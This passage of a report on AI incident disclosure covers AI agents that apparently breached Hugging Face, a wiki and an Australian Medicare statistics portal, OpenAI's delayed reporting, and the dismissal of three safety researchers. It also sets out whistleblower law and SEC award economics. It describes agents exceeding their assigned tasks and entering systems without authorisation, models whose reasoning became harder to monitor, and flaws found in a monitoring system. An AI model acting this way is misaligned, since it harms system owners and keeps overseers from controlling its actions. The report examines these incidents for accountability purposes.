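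Some authorities had already asked for this kind of information. After the Hugging Face breach, two members of Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, had asked OpenAI in a letter whether it knew of similar cases. Ryan said OpenAI refused to answer. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents within 15 days, and the most severe within two. The European Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had received a report about the wiki, but wouldn't say when. If the report arrived in August, the Commission knew about the incident before the public did. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project said the transparency laws passed so far in the United States would not have covered these events.

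### Medicare and the sites found later

On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. The agent retrieved public and non-public data, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patients' records.

The dates are unusually precise because a senator, Fatima Payman, asked for the government's correspondence, and a minister released almost 100 pages of it in November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses these documents to reconstruct what happened:

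- **12 August:** by this date, 54 days after the breach, OpenAI's security team had recorded it. The team found it while going back over billions of training and evaluation runs.
- **10 September:** after another 29 days, OpenAI emailed Services Australia about a "security vulnerability". It used an address meant for tips from the public.
- **11 September:** the agency's security staff noticed the email almost 36 hours after it arrived, in a daily check of the inbox.
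- **15 September:** they confirmed that the vulnerability existed.
- **19 September:** the prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials had heard about it by now, nine days after the email.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 23 September (Smalley and Greig, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*), 96 days after it happened. OpenAI told no one in the Australian government for the first 83 days, and the government spent the other 13 checking the report and deciding what to do. The emails show that officials worried the company would announce the breach before they were ready.

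OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and said it should have handled its response better. *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, repeated this to Australian lawmakers on 6 October. The 29 days after OpenAI noticed are harder to excuse than the 54 days before, because by then the company knew which agency to call.

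On 26 August, OpenAI published its report on the Hugging Face breach and promised to go on sharing what it learned. By then its security team had known about the Medicare incident for at least two weeks and, if Reuters' sources are right, its officials also knew about the wiki. The post summarising the report mentions neither, so its readers had no reason to think that anything else had happened. OpenAI's spokesperson said that the wiki was unrelated to Hugging Face and so did not belong in a report on that incident.

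Within hours of the wiki report, outside volunteers began searching for other places where agents had gathered, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that they had found 12 more websites by 9 September. Later that month, press reports added US government websites to the list, and Axios reported thousands of security incidents. That total depends heavily on how an incident is defined, since an agent that tries to open a blocked page and an agent that steals a password might each count as one.

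### What insiders contributed

Insiders didn't break the news of the Hugging Face, wiki or Medicare incidents, but this is weak evidence that they rarely reveal such things. If insiders normally exposed half of all serious incidents before anyone else did, they would still miss three in a row one time in eight. These three also came from one company in one summer, so a single cause, such as fear of dismissal or ignorance of what the agents were doing, could explain why insiders didn't reveal any of them first. An insider may also have reported one of them to a regulator in confidence.

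Outsiders could also detect the incidents in which agents left traces on other people's computers, because a victim could complain or someone could find a public page. The agents' break-in to OpenAI's own research systems in July left nothing for outsiders to find, and the public knows about it because OpenAI disclosed it. If the company had kept quiet, only an insider could have revealed it.

When insiders contributed, they showed what the company knew. The researchers who studied the wiki could count edits and read logs, but they needed people inside OpenAI to tell them that officials had discussed the incident and decided to say nothing. In Australia, the same kind of information came from government files two months after the announcement.

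### A resignation and two dozen unnamed sources

Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned publicly in September, prompting a reaction in Congress. On 24 November, Axios published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe to release*, an article based on more than two dozen unnamed sources.

A resignation in protest shows what one informed person believes, and how strongly. In the model of the insider's choice, someone who resigns accepts much of L in advance, because they lose their salary and any unvested shares whatever the company does, so they are unlikely to be bluffing. The belief may still be wrong, and people often leave a job for several reasons.

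A public resignation also reveals the researcher's name, so members of Congress can find out what the researcher worked on and invite them to testify. This may be partly why one resignation can influence politicians more than a larger number of anonymous warnings.

The fear in Axios' headline is an opinion about risk, not a test result, and part of the risk was already public. When OpenAI introduced its Astra model in September, it disclosed that Astra's written reasoning revealed much less about possible misbehaviour than its predecessor's did. The Hugging Face breach had shown what agents could do when nobody was watching them closely. The headline added that people inside the companies were worried too, which is useful to know because employees may have seen test results that the companies haven't published.

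The fear doesn't necessarily put employees at odds with their managers either, since a company may be holding back an unreleased model for the same reason. But holding a model back doesn't make it safe, as the internal model behind most of the Hugging Face breach showed. The more useful question for a reporter is what the company is letting such a model do now.

### What many sources can establish

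Whether two dozen sources are much more convincing than two depends on how each source learned the information and what they claim.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance (odds of 1 to 4) that a company cut short its safety tests, and an employee is three times as likely to report this if it is true as if it is false. After one such report the odds are 3 to 4, or 43%. After three independent reports they are 27 to 4, or 87%. But if all three employees heard the story from the same colleague, their reports count as only one, and the reader's estimate should stay at about 43%.

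For 24 independent sources, the same arithmetic gives odds of about 70 billion to one. No newspaper report justifies that much confidence, so the sources can't be fully independent. People who work together go to the same meetings, read the same internal messages and talk to each other, and a reporter who already has a story in mind may ask them all the same leading question.

How the reporter found them also matters. If 2% of the employees at a company of 4,000 think its next model is too dangerous to release, that is 80 people, and a determined reporter could find two dozen of them. The reporter could also find two dozen if half the company, or 2,000 people, thought so. The published article might look the same in both cases. It would establish that more than a few people share the worry, but not that it is typical.

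A survey would do better on this point. If 60 of 200 randomly chosen employees said the model was too dangerous, the share among all employees would probably be between 24% and 36%. This assumes that those chosen answered and that they trusted the promise of anonymity. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers that autumn probably made such promises harder to believe.

Even a perfect survey would only measure opinion. If everyone who is worried has read the same internal test report, their agreement adds little to what the report shows, and an error in the test would mislead all of them. To find out whether the model is dangerous, outsiders would need the report itself, including the number of trials, the conditions and the failures. METR could say that about 700 agents took part in the attack because it had the transcripts. An employee speaking from memory might have given only a vague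 estimate, such as "hundreds".

Unnamed sources are much better evidence about events they witnessed. Reuters needed only two for its claim that OpenAI already knew about the wiki, because someone in the right job would know this. The company's own statement soon supported the claim. A reporter can strengthen such a claim by interviewing each source separately and asking for details that a rumour wouldn't include, such as who was in the room and what day it was. The article can then tell readers how many sources were present and how many heard about it afterwards, which is more useful than the total.

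## The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers and the law on disclosure

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information. The researchers say they were doing their jobs, which for two of them involved regular contact with safety organisations outside the company.

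Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face breach, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which examined the breach from outside. Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

Before joining OpenAI, all three worked on a 2025 paper about monitorability, meaning how well people or software can catch misbehaviour by reading a model's written reasoning. Korbak later helped find out why OpenAI's Astra models had become harder to monitor in this way.

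### What each side says

In its first statement, OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". It also alleged a pattern of misconduct, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). The statement did not identify the information.

The researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, replied on 8 October with *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a four-page letter to the bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI. The letter gives a separate explanation for each of them.

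Korbak's case concerns his communication with METR. The letter says the Hugging Face investigation was unprecedented and that OpenAI was still writing its policies during it. Korbak tried to follow the policies as they were at the time, and thought close communication was necessary to build trust with the evaluators. He wrote on X that talking to METR had been his job, and that OpenAI told him, verbally but not in writing, that it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR.

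Balesni was trying to get several AI companies to commit to keeping their models monitorable, and he could hardly do that without talking to people at other organisations. According to the letter, he discussed this work with board members and senior executives, checked in with his managers and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

In Wang's account, which does not involve outside evaluators, an executive had given her access to an email account for recruiting. When she no longer needed the access, she asked the IT department to remove it, but the department failed to do so. The executive's messages appeared in her inbox mixed with her own, and she opened a sensitive one by accident. She says she told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove the access.

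All three deny giving The Information the material for a September article about the technique behind Astra. Korbak and colleagues say the article damaged their own efforts to get companies to agree on limits. They also mention a rumour about a shared board-level memo and say OpenAI never raised it with them.

OpenAI responded the next day that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports. The News International's *OpenAI explains why it fired 3 researchers amid ‘suspicious’ exit claims* (2026) reports that the company also said its investigation had found a serious breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter". OpenAI agreed with the researchers that keeping frontier models monitorable requires a commitment from the whole industry, and said it was finalising contracts with outside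 assessors.

The two accounts may be compatible. An employee can do assigned work in a way that breaks a genuine rule, and the company can enforce that rule partly because it dislikes the work.

More details came out later in October. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's security team asked all three to unlock their own phones. The team reportedly discovered that some of them had set their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher outside the company, to delete messages automatically. OpenAI reportedly considered Signal an unapproved app but said its use was not the only reason for the dismissals. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reports that the company suspected the researchers of leaking model designs to an outside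 expert, and that they deny wrongdoing.

Disappearing messages are weak evidence of a leak, because people who work on security may turn them on by habit, not only people with something to hide. Once deleted, the messages can't clear an employee either. OpenAI has an ordinary reason to require approved apps, because a court can order a company to produce its records.

### What neither side has published

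Neither side has published the messages, the policies in force when the researchers sent them, or the findings of OpenAI's investigation. Outsiders therefore don't know what information the company is talking about, who received it, or whether the recipient was already allowed to have it. If Korbak told METR something it could already see under its agreement with OpenAI, he revealed very little. But if someone described the design of an unreleased model to a person with no such agreement, most technology companies would treat it as a serious breach.

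Both sides may have good reasons for saying so little. OpenAI can't easily describe a secret without revealing it, and it could face a defamation claim if it made a detailed accusation. The researchers probably still owe the company a duty of confidentiality, which they could breach by publishing their messages to defend themselves.

Colleagues who don't know why the three were dismissed have to guess. Wang warned them that people who "raise concerns or work closely with outside safety groups" could be next. If OpenAI published the rule that the three broke, staff could tell whether their own work complied with it. The letter similarly asks for a clear statement of how employees may work with outside safety organisations. The question will arise more often if OpenAI keeps Sam Altman's 12 September promise to give independent evaluators continuing access like an employee's.

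### What an insider can lose, and under which law

In California, an employer can normally dismiss someone for any legal reason or for no reason. If the researchers sued OpenAI, they would have to show that the company dismissed them for something the law protects or broke some other duty it owed them. OpenAI would not have to prove that they did anything wrong. An insider who discloses information can also face several consequences besides dismissal.

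A confidentiality agreement usually covers everything an employee learns that isn't public, and usually continues after the employee leaves. A company can ask a court to stop further disclosures and to award damages for earlier ones, but it may struggle to quantify its loss if the leaked document was embarrassing but had no commercial value. Courts are reluctant to enforce such agreements against people who report suspected crimes to the authorities.

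The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 applies to a narrower class of information. The information must be valuable because others don't know it, and the owner must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. A model's design would often qualify. If the disclosure was wilful and malicious, a court can add up to twice the damages, so a loss of $3 million could cost the employee $9 million. Criminal penalties go up to ten years in prison, but prosecutors must prove that the person meant to benefit someone other than the owner economically, which most whistleblowers don't intend.

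The act also lets people disclose trade secrets in confidence to an official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law. This immunity covers court filings under seal and applies under both federal and state trade secret law. A company that doesn't mention the immunity in its confidentiality agreement with an employee can't claim extra damages or its legal fees from that employee.

Under the act, disclosure counts as misappropriation only if the owner did not give "express or implied" consent. This could matter a great deal for someone in Korbak's position, because an employee whom a company appoints as its contact for an evaluator has consent to tell the evaluator some things. How much the employee may share is hard to determine, especially if the company was still writing its policy.

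**Computer access.** The immunity doesn't excuse someone who obtained the material by breaking into a system. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation or beyond the access one has. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police sergeant who searched a licence-plate database in exchange for money had not broken this law, because he was allowed to use the database, although not for that purpose. An engineer who opens a file that their account can open is therefore fairly safe under this statute, even if they mean to send the file to a regulator. The Court did not decide whether a written policy, without any technical barrier, can put a file off limits.

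California's own computer crime law is stricter. It can apply to someone who logs in with a valid password and then takes or copies data without permission, although it exempts acts within the scope of a person's job. Wang says she had permission at first, tried to give it up and opened one message by mistake. OpenAI has not publicly accused her of a computer crime, and a company can dismiss someone for far less serious conduct.

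California law also governs requests to see an employee's phone. Employers generally may not ask for access to personal messages and accounts, but they may request material they reasonably believe is relevant to an investigation of misconduct. Signal encrypts messages as they travel between phones, but this does not protect an insider who feels unable to refuse when security staff ask to see the screen.

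A dismissed employee normally loses unvested shares, and the company does not have to win a lawsuit first. This makes equity the most immediate part of L, the insider's loss in the first section's model. OpenAI promised in 2024 not to cancel vested shares. The amount the three researchers lost is not public.

Many American employment contracts send disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. Federal law generally makes these agreements binding, even when the employee's claim comes from a state statute. There is no jury, and hearings are private, so a dismissed whistleblower could win without the public seeing the evidence. The Supreme Court held in *EEOC v. Waffle House* (2002) that an arbitration agreement doesn't bind a regulator that never signed it, but the regulator has to choose to bring a case.

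### The same document, four recipients

An engineer might have a memo describing a kind of sabotage that their company's monitors fail to catch. Material like this exists. METR and Redwood Research tested OpenAI's internal monitoring system in a three-week pilot that ended on 11 August, and METR reported vulnerabilities in the version it examined. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI told METR that it had patched the vulnerabilities affecting production, but METR did not verify the patches.

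The engineer's legal position depends heavily on who receives the memo. The table covers an engineer who obtained the memo lawfully, works in California and shares it without the company's explicit permission.

| Recipient | Confidentiality agreement | Trade secret law | Protection from retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| State Attorney General, in confidence | The company can't use it to block a report that state law protects | Immune, if the sole purpose is to report a suspected violation of law | Yes, if the report meets the tests in the statute |
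| Outside evaluator | Probably a breach, unless the engineer's role allows it | Liable, unless the company gave implied consent | Little or none for this disclosure |
| Reporter | Breach | Liable | Little or none |
| Public, posted online | Breach | Liable, with larger damages likely because the secret is gone | Little or none |

An outside evaluator may understand the memo better than anyone else in the table, and may be able to test its claim. An evaluator bound by its own confidentiality agreement is also much less likely than a newspaper to spread the information. But an engineer who sends the memo to an evaluator has barely more legal protection than one who posts it online. California's shield law protects reporters from being held in contempt of court for refusing to name their sources, and evaluators generally have no equivalent.

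The first row also has a gap, because the trade secret immunity requires a suspected violation of law. If the memo reveals a danger that breaks no rule, SB 53 may still protect the engineer from retaliation for sending it to the Attorney General, but by its wording, the federal immunity doesn't apply. Suing over such a report would badly damage the company's reputation, and a court might well treat the lawsuit as retaliation. Still, a lawyer consulted beforehand would probably tell the engineer that some risk remains. The immunity covers that consultation only if the engineer suspects a violation.

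### Who can use SB 53

SB 53's whistleblower rules protect a "covered employee", defined as someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These incidents include loss of control over a model that results in injury, and a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A researcher who tests models for sabotage should qualify, but a recruiter who sees an alarming email probably wouldn't, and neither would a contractor or an employee of METR.

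The employee must have reasonable cause to believe the information shows either that the developer has violated SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. A developer violates SB 53 if, for example, it breaks its published safety framework or makes a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk. The statute defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of a listed kind, such as a model helping with a biological weapon or evading its developer's control.

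The Hugging Face breach shows how high the first threshold is. A cyberattack by a model without meaningful human oversight is on the list, but what the agents took falls far short of $1 billion in damage. An employee who warned about it in May would have had to argue that the same behaviour could foreseeably lead to something much worse. It would have been easier to show that the company had skipped a precaution it promised in its framework.

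The recipient of a disclosure can be the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager with authority over the employee, or a colleague covered by the law who has authority to investigate or fix the problem. The list does not include reporters, outside evaluators or members of the public. A large developer must also provide an anonymous internal reporting process.

An employee who suffers retaliation can sue, ask a court for an order against the retaliation while the case continues, and recover legal fees if the suit succeeds. The rule on proof is fairly generous to the employee, who has to show that a protected report was more likely than not a contributing factor in the dismissal. The company then has to show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway for legitimate, independent reasons.

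Suppose a judge thinks there is a 60% chance that a company would have dismissed a researcher over Signal messages alone, even if the researcher had reported nothing. That would be enough for the company to win an ordinary civil case, but not a case under SB 53, where the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that its claim is highly probable. This higher standard helps the researcher only after they have proved that a protected report contributed to the dismissal.

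Employees outside SB 53's definition can rely on California's general whistleblower statute if they report suspected lawbreaking. It uses the same test, and it doesn't protect disclosures to the press either.

### When European law protects going public

The EU Whistleblower Directive is one of the few laws that protect some disclosures to the public. It sets minimum rules that each member state puts into its own law. Since August 2026 it has applied to reports of breaches of the AI Act.

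The Directive also protects many more people than SB 53 does, including employees, former employees, job applicants, self-employed workers, shareholders, volunteers and contractors' staff, and their work need not involve safety. They must have reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true and concerns a breach of EU law in an area that the Directive covers. A breach includes conduct that defeats the purpose of the rules, so the definition can cover some behaviour that is technically legal, but it doesn't cover every danger from AI.

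A person may go public in either of two situations:

- They have already reported to an authority, with or without reporting inside the company first, and no appropriate action followed in time. The limit is normally three months, or six in justified cases.
- They have reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest, such as a risk of irreversible damage. The same exception applies if reporting to an authority would risk retaliation or be unlikely to work, for instance because someone may destroy the evidence.

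About six weeks passed between the first signs of the agents' behaviour and the Hugging Face breach, so an employee who had reported those signs to an authority would still have been in the three-month wait when the breach happened. They could have relied on the exception for imminent danger, but they would have had to decide alone, in June, whether an odd message board was dangerous enough. A court would decide much later whether their belief in the danger had been reasonable.

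The Directive's remedies fill several gaps in American law. If a whistleblower shows that they made a protected disclosure and then suffered harm, the court presumes that the harm was retaliation, and the employer has to justify it on other grounds. The Directive also protects whistleblowers from liability for revealing trade secrets if they had reasonable grounds to think the disclosure was necessary, though it doesn't excuse a separate crime committed to obtain the material. Employers can't use an arbitration agreement to take these rights away.

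These rights come from the law of a member state. A researcher employed in California by a California company would probably gain nothing from them, even if the model was sold in Europe.

### The federal bill

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, S. 1792, would give American insiders wider protection than SB 53. Senator Grassley introduced it with support from both parties, and Representatives Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu introduced a version in the House. It has not become law, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027.

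As introduced, the bill would protect current and former employees and contractors, whether or not they work on safety. They could report a violation of federal law connected with AI, a security weakness that might let someone steal the technology, or a company's failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The danger could be lawful, and the bill sets no minimum number of deaths. The safety tester in LawAI's bioweapon example would have a much easier case under this bill than under California's general statute.

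Reports could go to a regulator, the US Attorney General, Congress, or someone inside the company with authority to deal with the matter. A dismissed employee would first complain to the Department of Labor and could take the case to a federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days. The remedies would include getting the job back and double back pay, and companies could not force these claims into arbitration.

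But the bill wouldn't protect a report to a newspaper or an outside evaluator. It doesn't define an appropriate response to a danger, so an employee could sincerely think that a company had done too little and still lose. Double back pay may also be small compared with lost shares. An engineer with a $300,000 salary who was out of work for a year would receive $600,000. If the same engineer had also forfeited $4 million of unvested shares, the size of the award would depend mostly on whether the court counted them. Ganz and Koch therefore want legislators to mention equity explicitly.

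### The facts that would decide the researchers' case

Under SB 53, Korbak and Balesni would probably count as covered employees if their work was as the letter describes. Wang's case is less clear because Forlini calls her a programme manager, while the letter says she co-led the safety cases programme. Her responsibilities would matter more than her title, so she would have a good argument for being covered too if her team assessed whether models could cause serious incidents.

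Messages to METR or Greenblatt would not be protected reports, since neither is on SB 53's list of recipients. The researchers would need to have made another report before OpenAI dismissed them, such as a warning to a manager or an official. According to the letter, Balesni discussed monitorability with board members and senior executives. Whether this counts depends on what he told them. A general worry that models are becoming harder to monitor might be too vague, but a test result showing that a particular model could escape its monitors might meet the threshold, as might evidence that OpenAI was breaking its own framework.

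They would then have to connect the report to the dismissal. Their case would be stronger if the people who decided to dismiss them knew about the report and had complained about it, or if the investigation began soon after the report. Their case would be weaker if the investigation began for an unrelated reason, such as the search for whoever talked to The Information, and the decision-makers had never heard of the report.

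OpenAI's treatment of other staff could be the most revealing evidence. If dozens of employees used Signal to talk to outside researchers and the company dismissed only those who had criticised it, a judge would want to know why. Its explanation would be much stronger if it had dismissed others for the same conduct, including people who had never raised a safety concern. In Wang's case, the IT department's records should show when she asked for her access to the mailbox to be removed and how many of the executive's messages she opened.

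The written policies also matter, as does anything managers said about them. Korbak's case is stronger if a manager had approved how he communicated with METR, and weaker if someone had told him to stop. But even if he followed every rule, that alone wouldn't give him a claim under SB 53, because a company that dismisses an employee by mistake, or for a bad but lawful reason, has not retaliated against a whistleblower.

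## The SEC and CFTC whistleblower awards

Laws against retaliation can at best give back what an insider lost by reporting. Two American regulators, the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), also pay for reports. The CFTC regulates futures and other derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on the price of something else. Congress created both award programmes in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size* (Wang, 2026) quotes a Senate committee that wanted ample rewards because people who tell the truth often risk "career suicide".

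### One tip, from filing to payment

Suppose a publicly traded AI developer writes in its annual report that outside experts test each of its models for dangerous capabilities before release. An engineer knows that the company released two models without these tests, and has emails in which managers discuss keeping the claim in the report. This example is invented, but the steps are the SEC's actual procedure.

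Because the engineer wants to stay anonymous, they have to file through a lawyer. They sign the form under penalty of perjury, the lawyer keeps the signed copy, and the SEC receives a version without the name. The SEC has to learn who the engineer is before it pays them.

The SEC pays only for original information that someone gives voluntarily. Original information comes from a person's own knowledge or analysis and is new to the agency. The tip also has to arrive before the SEC or certain other authorities ask the person about the subject. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) says the agency rejects award claims from people who never sent it their information. The engineer would get nothing for giving the emails only to a newspaper, even if the article led directly to an SEC case.

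People whose main job is compliance or internal audit also generally can't claim an award for what they learn in that job. There are exceptions, for instance if 120 days have passed since they told senior people at the company. A researcher who tests models probably isn't in this group, but someone employed to check whether the company follows its own safety framework might be, and that person is especially likely to notice a broken commitment.

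If the SEC opens an investigation, the engineer may have to help for years, explaining documents and naming witnesses. An award requires the case to end in sanctions above $1 million, counting both penalties and disgorgement (the repayment of illegal gains). The SEC then posts a notice on its website, and the engineer has 90 days to apply. Staff make a preliminary recommendation and the commissioners decide. The engineer can appeal a refusal to a federal court, but not the percentage awarded if it is within the legal range.

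That range is 10% to 30% of the money the SEC collects, and it applies to all the whistleblowers in a case together. They can also receive a share of what other authorities collect in related cases. If the company pays $12 million, a single whistleblower gets between $1.2 million and $3.6 million. If the company can't pay, the whistleblower gets nothing. In September 2025 the SEC granted an award to someone who had saved its staff a lot of time on a complicated case, but paid nothing because it had collected no money.

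### What raises or lowers an award

Since December 2020, the SEC has presumed that a whistleblower should get the full 30% if that comes to $5 million or less and nothing counts against them. This covers cases that bring in up to about $16.7 million. Above that, the SEC weighs each claim, so a whistleblower can get less from a larger case. For example, they would get $3.6 million by default from a $12 million case but might get only $2 million from a $20 million case.

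The SEC gives most weight to how important the information was. It also pays more to people who help during the investigation, report violations that are still harming investors or happened partly abroad, or use their company's own reporting system. It pays less to people who wait unreasonably long to report, take part in the wrongdoing or profit from it, or interfere with internal reporting. In fiscal 2025 it cut eight awards for delay and four for involvement, but none for interference. An engineer who waits a year to report so that more shares vest could therefore lose part of the award.

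The SEC can permanently bar a person who makes three or more award claims that are frivolous or have no plausible connection to the case. It barred five people in fiscal 2025. The bar applies to award claims, not tips, so it doesn't affect an insider who honestly misreads a document. The threat of prosecution for perjury is meant to deter deliberate lies, but SEC investigators have to catch honest mistakes. The law firm Orrick (2026) reports that the agency closed 1,095 investigated matters in fiscal 2025 without taking enforcement action. These came from all sources, not just whistleblowers, and the SEC can close a matter for lack of proof even when the suspicion is correct.

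Awards have to be very large to change a well-paid AI engineer's decision about whether to report. In the first section's example, the engineer had a 5% chance of a $10 million award. The SEC can award at most 30% of the money it collects, so it would have to collect more than $33 million to pay that much.

### Retaliation and Rule 21F-17

Dodd-Frank lets a dismissed whistleblower sue in federal court for their job back, double back pay and legal fees. In *Digital Realty v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court limited this protection to people who had reported to the SEC. Crowell & Moring's *SEC Whistleblower Office Reports Record Numbers for FY2018* (2018) suggests that the ruling helped cause that year's record number of tips.

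An older law, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, protects staff of listed companies who report suspected investor fraud, even if they tell only a manager. They have to complain to the Department of Labor within 180 days, and the law doesn't double their back pay.

Dodd-Frank's retaliation rules partly conflict with how the SEC sets awards. The SEC may pay more to someone who reported internally, but if the company dismisses that person before they contact the SEC, they have no retaliation claim under Dodd-Frank. An employee who reports internally and then goes to the SEC within 120 days keeps the date of the first report for award purposes. This doesn't protect their job, so a cautious lawyer might advise them to make both reports on the same day.

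SEC Rule 21F-17 forbids impeding anyone from communicating with the SEC about a possible securities violation, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The wording of an agreement can be enough to violate the rule, so the SEC doesn't have to prove that anyone stayed silent. The 2024 complaint about OpenAI's contracts relied on this rule.

The rule also applies to private companies. In 2023 Monolith Resources, a private energy company, agreed to pay $225,000 because its separation agreements made departing staff give up whistleblower awards. The complaint accused OpenAI of using a similar term. According to Carlton Fields' *Is SEC Whistleblower Program Topping Out?*, the SEC brought 11 cases over attempts to impede whistleblowers in fiscal 2024, more than twice as many as the year before. One ended in an $18 million fine, a record for this kind of case.

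But the rule covers only communication with the SEC. A company that exempts reports to the SEC can still forbid its staff to talk to a journalist or an outside evaluator.

### What the SEC has paid

In fiscal 2026, which ended on 30 September, the SEC awarded more than $158 million to 65 people. The figures come from *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (Smoak, 2026), which summarises the agency's 16 November report and appears on the website of a law firm that represents whistleblowers. Figures for the earlier years are from Wang.

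| Fiscal year | People awarded | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 68 | $600 million | $8.8 million |
| 2024 | 47 | $255 million | $5.4 million |
| 2025 | 48 | $60 million | $1.25 million |
| 2026 | 65 | $158 million | $2.4 million |

The totals depend heavily on a few decisions. Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026* reports that the SEC refused all 24 claims it decided in the first three months of fiscal 2026. By 10 August it had granted 25 people $88 million in disclosed awards, and nearly 90% of that went to three people, who received $50 million, $20 million and $7 million. It awarded about $70 million more in the last seven weeks of the fiscal year, so Wang's headline about a historic low in average award size was out of date within two months.

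Her figures on typical awards are more useful to an insider. Of those 25 people, 14 received less than $500,000 and only six received more than $1 million. The median Anthropic engineer earns more than $500,000 a year, according to the self-reported pay data in the first section.

Stephen Kohn, the lawyer who wrote to the SEC about OpenAI's contracts, told Wang that it takes large awards to persuade senior executives to report, and that the SEC's small awards and refusals on technical grounds defeat the purpose of the programme. Kohn represents whistleblowers, so he has an interest in larger awards. His argument is still plausible for people with a lot of equity, because an award of $400,000 is unlikely to persuade someone who could lose $5 million.

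### Why awards divided by tips is not a success rate

The SEC received about 27,000 whistleblower tips in fiscal 2025 and made awards to 48 people, or roughly one award for every 560 tips (0.18%). This ratio is a poor estimate of an insider's chance of being paid, for several reasons.

First, two people sent about 12,000 of the tips. Excluding them cuts the total to 15,000 and raises the ratio to 0.32%, even though the remaining tips are no better than before. These two people also distort the trend. They sent about 7,000 tips in fiscal 2023 and 14,000 in fiscal 2024, while everyone else sent about 11,000 in each of those years, according to Carlton Fields. Between fiscal 2024 and 2025, the total rose by about 2,000, but tips from everyone else rose by about 4,000, or more than a third.

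An investigation, a settlement and an award claim can also easily take five years in total, so most of the 48 people paid in fiscal 2025 had sent their tips in earlier years. If exactly 1% of tips earned an award after five years, and the annual number of tips doubled from 10,000 to 20,000 in that time, the SEC would make 100 awards in a year with 20,000 tips, an apparent rate of 0.5%.

Senders classified 55% of the tips as concerning market manipulation or fraudulent investment offers, and only 11% as concerning corporate disclosures and finances, the category the engineer's tip would probably fall into. Many of the 27,000 tips may have come from investors who had lost money and had no inside knowledge. An engineer with emails and a good lawyer should have a much better chance than the average sender, but the report doesn't give a figure for people like that.

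The ratio also misses useful tips. A tip might lead to a case with sanctions of $800,000, which is below the threshold, or point investigators towards a second, larger fraud. The sender might never apply for an award.

In fiscal 2025 the SEC gave awards to 48 people and issued final refusals to 275, so about 15% of the people it decided on got an award, which is very different from the rate per tip. It is no better as an estimate of an insider's chances, because anyone who has ever sent a tip can respond to a posted notice, however weak the connection, while most people whose tips led nowhere never apply. Calculating a true rate would require separating out the insiders' tips from a single year and following them until the last case closed.

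### Falling enforcement

Awards are a share of what the SEC collects, so fewer and smaller cases eventually mean less money for whistleblowers. The SEC (2026) reports bringing 348 enforcement actions in fiscal 2026 and obtaining orders for $1.095 billion. A court in another case had already dealt with $235 million of this, leaving $860 million. That is about two-thirds less than Orrick's comparable figure for fiscal 2025, which is about $2.7 billion after excluding similar overlaps and an old Ponzi case. Law360's *SEC Reports Continued Decline In Enforcement Actions* reports a 22% fall in the number of cases.

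SEC whistleblower awards could total at most $258 million for fiscal 2026, down from $810 million for fiscal 2025. These ceilings are 30% of the money ordered in each year's SEC cases, and they assume that whistleblowers helped with every case and that the SEC collects every dollar. Real awards will be far lower.

Awards rose in fiscal 2026 despite this because they lag several years behind enforcement, so the SEC was still rewarding people for cases it had brought when it was more active. Payments also lag behind awards. In fiscal 2025 the SEC paid whistleblowers $170 million, nearly three times what it awarded that year. The money comes from a fund that the SEC fills with sanctions, which still held $319 million at the end of the year. The agency therefore isn't short of money for awards, but new cases that qualify for them may become scarce.

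In the model of the insider's choice, fewer cases reduce p and smaller sanctions reduce R. If both halve, pR falls by three-quarters. An insider deciding today should care more about how many cases the SEC will bring in the next few years than about how much it paid last year.

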